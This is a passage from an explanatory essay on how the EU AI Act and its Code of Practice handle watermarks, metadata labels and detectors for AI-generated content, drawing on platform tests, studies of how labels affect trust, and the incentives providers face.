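Chinese companies are less certain to comply. According to the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), only one Chinese provider, MiniMax, had published the summary of training data that another part of the AI Act requires. Chinese companies know how to mark content because Chinese law already requires it, but a company that ignores one duty under the Act may well ignore another.

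Openly downloadable models are a bigger gap. Software can add a text watermark only while it is choosing each word, so people who run a model on their own computer can leave it out. Bontcheva and colleagues encourage companies that publish models to build the watermark into the model itself, but don't require it. Signatories of the Code normally have to forbid users to remove metadata marks on purpose, but for free and open-source systems they only have to recommend against it in the documentation.

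Older output will also stay unmarked, and some marked files lose their marks through ordinary use. When the technology site The Decoder saved a video from OpenAI's video generator Sora with a right-click and "Save as", the copy had no signed metadata. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* also reports that when the metadata was still there, OpenAI's ChatGPT confidently said it was missing. People also remove marks deliberately. Axios' *Spot a Sora fake, while you still can* (2025) reports that guides to removing Sora's visible logo appeared within a week of the app's release.

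### What platforms did with marked files

In October 2025 The Washington Post made a video with Sora, checked that the file contained signed metadata naming OpenAI, and posted it on eight social media platforms with the default settings. *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) reports that all eight removed the metadata. Only YouTube told viewers anything, by putting "Altered or synthetic content" in a description they had to click to see. One video can't show how often platforms remove metadata, but several of the companies had publicly promised to use this metadata standard.

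Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, ran a larger test the same month. Over three weeks it published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on five platforms, which labelled 169 of them. TikTok labelled videos from its own built-in tool but no others, and Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* describes a second test in March 2026, which used more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools.

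| Test | Material | Platforms | Share labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | 1 video | 8 | 1 platform, in the description |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts | 5 | 33% overall; Pinterest did best with 55% |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 images and videos | 5 | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%, YouTube about 50%, TikTok about a third, Instagram 14% (15 of 105) |

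Every platform except Instagram improved between the two Indicator tests. The results also depended on which company's AI had made the file. IPTC notes that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI's models in March. Instagram recognised some images from Meta AI that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed. Meta apparently wasn't adding signed metadata to images from its chatbot site, although the company sits on the steering committee of the group behind the standard.

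The testers used tools from companies that had promised to mark their output, and they didn't disguise the files. A student who hands in AI text has to get past a detector, but an uploader on Instagram in March had about a six in seven chance of avoiding a label without trying.

### Measurements since August 2026

Those tests took place before Article 50 applied. The largest count since then comes from Resemble AI, which sells software for detecting synthetic media. Rijo (2026) reports in *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* that the company collected 37,768 images and videos from Facebook and Instagram advertisements in September. Its detector classified 3,379 of them as AI-generated or manipulated. Only two of those mentioned AI in the text of the advertisement, and none of the 971 files it checked for provenance metadata had any.

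Resemble profits from such findings, and the article gives no false positive rate for its detector. If the tool wrongly flags 1 per cent of genuine files, about 350 of the 3,379 were genuine. The count also doesn't establish thousands of breaches. About 30 per cent of the flagged files didn't look like real photographs or footage, and many of those probably needed no label. Resemble also couldn't find out where most of the advertisements had run, and therefore which country's law applied. The generators may never have added the missing metadata, or Meta may have removed it. Still, with only two disclosures, most of these advertisers evidently weren't telling people about AI, even if the detector was very inaccurate.

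Music services have similar gaps. In *Music streaming platforms failed to label AI-generated songs, leaked report shows*, Lee (2026) names Sienna Rose and Enlly Blue as well-known AI artists whom Deezer, Tidal, Apple Music, Spotify and YouTube had not labelled. As with other uploads, the AI Act does not require a service that only distributes the songs to label them.

Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports that in August, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for public detectors from 13 companies and found none for seven of them. Only one of the other six companies had a detector that recognised all the images from its own generator. Existing systems in the EU had until December to comply, but California's law already required large providers to offer a detector.

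### What people infer from a missing label

Once some content carries an AI label, people may assume that everything else is real. This assumption is more reasonable when the platform labels more of its AI-made content. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 realistic pictures in a feed are AI-made, and the platform never labels a genuine one by mistake. At LinkedIn's rate in March, it would label about 200 of the 300, leaving 100 AI-made pictures among the 800 without labels, or one in eight. At Instagram's rate, 27 per cent of the unlabelled pictures would be AI-made, hardly lower than the 30 per cent for the whole feed.

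In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 Instagram users in Germany twelve posts each, half of them with AI-generated or AI-altered images, and asked whether the events had really happened. Some participants saw no labels, and the others saw labels on three of the six AI images. On a scale from 0 to 1, a label lowered an image's perceived authenticity by about 0.09, while seeing labels on other images raised the perceived authenticity of unlabelled images by about 0.02.

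That rise was 0.024 for genuine photographs, where it was correct, and only 0.011 for unlabelled AI images, which was not statistically significant. The study was too small to separate the two reliably, but the results give little support to the fear that labels make people trust every unlabelled fake.

Other studies disagree about the size of the effect. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments with 11,044 people, in which labelling only some AI content made unlabelled content seem more authentic. *It Works When It Works* found almost no overall effect on unlabelled AI images, because labels also made people more sceptical in general, which offset the gain in credibility. Explaining how labelling works may not help much. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes that in earlier research on warning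 labels, unlabelled items gained credibility even after researchers explained the policy to participants.

The stronger evidence concerns claims rather than pictures. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025), which reports the experiment with 1,354 participants described earlier, found that people used the label as a shortcut for deciding whether a news post was true. When an AI image accompanied a false claim, participants recognised the claim as false 84.9 per cent of the time with a label and 82.1 per cent without one. Despite this small gain, participants who saw labels were slightly worse overall at telling true claims from false ones.

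One group in that experiment saw some AI images without labels and some human-made ones with wrong labels. They relied on the labels anyway, so false claims paired with unlabelled AI images misled them more often. A propagandist could benefit from this by using a tool that adds no mark.

Unlabelled fakes fool people outside experiments too. The Star's *AI videos have flooded social media. No one was ready* (2025) reports that Fox News, in an article it later removed, treated a fake video as evidence of public outrage over food stamps. A fake recording of Donald Trump berating the Cabinet got more than 3 million views on TikTok in a few days without an AI label. Neither case shows that labels elsewhere made viewers more trusting.

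### Real pictures dismissed as AI

The opposite mistake is to reject genuine evidence. PolitiFact (2026), an American fact-checking site, describes a post on X that falsely claimed a New York Times picture of huge crowds in Tehran was AI-generated. Researchers call the benefit of being able to dismiss real evidence this way the liar's dividend. Poynter, an American journalism institute, warns that politicians and even police have learned to use it.

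Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) describe experiments by Schiff and colleagues on politicians' responses to scandal, which suggest that such denials don't always work. When the evidence was a video, politicians who suggested it was disinformation gained no more support than those who said nothing, though there were some signs that attacking their opponents helped. Schiff and colleagues concluded that falsely calling a video a deepfake may largely fail. Their reasoning depends on people's tendency to believe what they see, which could weaken as fakes get better.

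Readers' doubts can harm a news outlet even when its pictures are real. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same article with either a news agency's photograph or a matching AI image. Many who saw the real photograph later thought it was synthetic. Among people who thought so, demand for the outlet's newsletter and ratings of its quality were about 10 percentage points lower. Part of that gap may come from readers who already distrusted the outlet and so were quicker to think its pictures fake. AI labels did little to correct the mistaken beliefs.

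AI marks can't settle disputes over whether a video is genuine. If an official calls a genuine video of police violence AI-generated, the person who filmed it can point out that it carries no mark. The official can reply that the mark was lost or that the maker used a tool that doesn't add one, and the platform tests show that both are plausible.

### Who makes the mark and who tests it

A company that signs the Code designs the mark, supplies the detector and tests both. Bontcheva and colleagues require a "high level of reliability" and low error rates but give no numbers. A provider could therefore decide that a 1 per cent false positive rate is low enough, although its detector would wrongly flag 10,000 of every million genuine files. Until the industry has recognised benchmarks, providers test against their own. They may involve independent experts but don't have to. The testing clauses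 don't give the public a right to see the results.

The sellers of plagiarism software also tested their own products, but AI companies have nearly the opposite incentive. Turnitin is paid to find suspicious text and gains when universities think cheating is common. An AI company is paid to generate content, and its detector earns nothing. PPC Land's *Meta faces 3% turnover fines in 5 days* (2026) describes detection as an ongoing operating cost. Some customers would also prefer output that nobody can recognise as AI-generated. Uuk's *The Watermarking Era* (2026) cites Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge, who points to evidence that people engage much less with media once they know AI made it. Höltervennhoff and colleagues summarise another study, which found that labels didn't change engagement.

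A provider loses little if its detector misses text from its own model, since the customer may be pleased. A detector that wrongly attributes somebody else's essay to the company's model usually harms a stranger. Market pressure alone therefore won't make the marks strong, though this doesn't mean providers build weak ones on purpose.

A review by the EBU (2026), the association of European public broadcasters, found that most detectors available in the summer of 2026 recognised only content from their own company's tools. OpenAI's detector could check images and sound but not video. A Reuters test in July found that Meta's detector missed some of Meta's own images after cropping, one of the most common edits. Meta said that the tool was a preview and that its watermark was designed to survive common edits, though not very heavy cropping.

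Regulation has probably helped, however. When The Washington Post ran its test in October 2025, OpenAI had not made its detector for Sora's invisible marks public. By the following summer, OpenAI, Meta and TikTok had all released public detectors, around the time the European and Californian rules took effect.

### Duties that plagiarism companies never had

The Code limits how companies can profit from detection. Ordinary users don't pay, so a signatory can't earn money from nervous writers as Turnitin's parent company did with WriteCheck. Providers must also delete uploaded files straight after the check, apart from a little data such as traffic logs. A detector therefore can't build a store of files like Turnitin's, and students who test a draft won't later have their final version matched to it.

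A signatory that replaces its detector must make sure the new one works at least as well and still recognises content with the old marks. If the company closes without a replacement, it must give the detector to the authorities. These rules matter because a watermark lasts as long as the text does. Etzioni points out that a student's first-year essay will still carry its mark two years later, when the university may by then have a tool that can read it.

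Signatories to the Code may not sell, offer or advertise tools whose purpose is to get around AI marks. The ban stops an AI company that signs from selling both detection and evasion tools, as Scribbr does, but it doesn't bind the companies that now sell humanisers unless they sign too.

By 2 February 2027 signatories must also make their watermark detectors work together. Currently, a journalist with a suspicious picture has to try each company's tool in turn. The Code lets providers fix this with a standard method for sending a file to all the relevant detectors, a public signpost in the content showing which detector to use, or a detector shared by several companies. These options would save time but wouldn't help with a picture from a generator that adds no mark.

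Public authorities can also ask for a signatory's compliance documents and for access to its marking and detection tools, a power universities did not have over Turnitin. The documents cover only what the provider chose to measure, but an authority with access to the tools could check the provider's error rates itself, which would make up for much of the weakness of in-house testing.

### Are layered marks worth the trouble?

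Bontcheva and colleagues defend using two kinds of mark together because one can survive when the other is lost. Suppose 1,000 AI images carry both metadata and a watermark, platforms strip the metadata from 900, and the watermark becomes unreadable in 200. If these losses are unrelated, about 180 images lose both marks and 820 can still be identified, compared with 100 if they had carried only metadata.

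The Washington Post's test shows why access to detectors matters too. Sora's videos carried signed metadata and an invisible watermark, but the platforms removed the metadata and only OpenAI could read the watermark. Under the Code, signatories must let the public check such videos and must test their marks against screenshots, compression, cropping, re-recording, paraphrasing and repeated translation. The drafters admit they can't guarantee what other companies and users will do with the marks. But most people who share AI content don't try to remove its marks, so marks that survive normal handling are enough for them.

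Etzioni's main criticism is that a watermark shows that a model was involved but not whether the work is careful or careless. Anyone determined to hide AI use can choose Grok or a downloadable model, so a missing mark does not prove that no AI was used. Etzioni therefore recommends judging the result rather than the tool.

This advice suits readers of a column or a memo, who mostly want to know whether the text is any good. It helps less with a realistic video of an event, because the video's quality doesn't show whether the event took place. A lecturer also needs to know what the student did. Etzioni is right that marks won't stop determined people, but Turnitin flags a large number of undisguised AI essays, which suggests that many people don't try to hide their use of AI. A mark can work for these people if their AI tool adds one and somebody checks for it.

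David Evan Harris, who helped write California's law, told Indicator that its March results showed companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously". This criticism applies more to platforms than to providers, who now have a legal duty to mark. The Code only encourages signatories that run platforms to preserve metadata marks, and the Washington Post's video lost its metadata on the platforms.

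### Signing genuine pictures instead

Marks could also identify genuine content, as when a camera signs the pictures it takes. The group behind the standard includes the camera makers Sony and Nikon and the Associated Press, according to The Washington Post. YouTube already displays "Captured with a camera" in a video's description if the metadata confirms it.

Certifying authentic content has an advantage over marking AI content. A news photographer will take care to preserve the camera's signature, whereas someone who makes a fake wants the AI mark to disappear. Höltervennhoff and colleagues recommend exploring ways to certify authentic content alongside AI labels. Labels on authentic content might also correct false impressions about unlabelled posts. Pawelczyk and colleagues cite an experiment with fact-checked headlines in which "verified" labels on some headlines removed the extra trust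 that people had placed in unmarked ones.

However, a camera's signature can't show that the caption is true or that nobody staged the scene, and a camera can sign a photo of a fake picture on a screen. Most genuine pictures have no signature, so if viewers learned to expect one, they might disbelieve a witness who filmed police violence on an old phone. Arosha Bandara of the Open University told The Washington Post that the "potential dystopia" is a world where people must mistrust every picture until someone authenticates it.

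Universities that ask students for drafts and version histories have the same problem, because honest students who lack them look suspicious. News agencies can more easily sign their pictures, since they choose their own equipment and have staff who can answer questions about a disputed photograph. They could start without expecting everyone else to do the same. But their signatures will reach readers on social media only if the platforms stop deleting them, as California law will require of large platforms from 2027.
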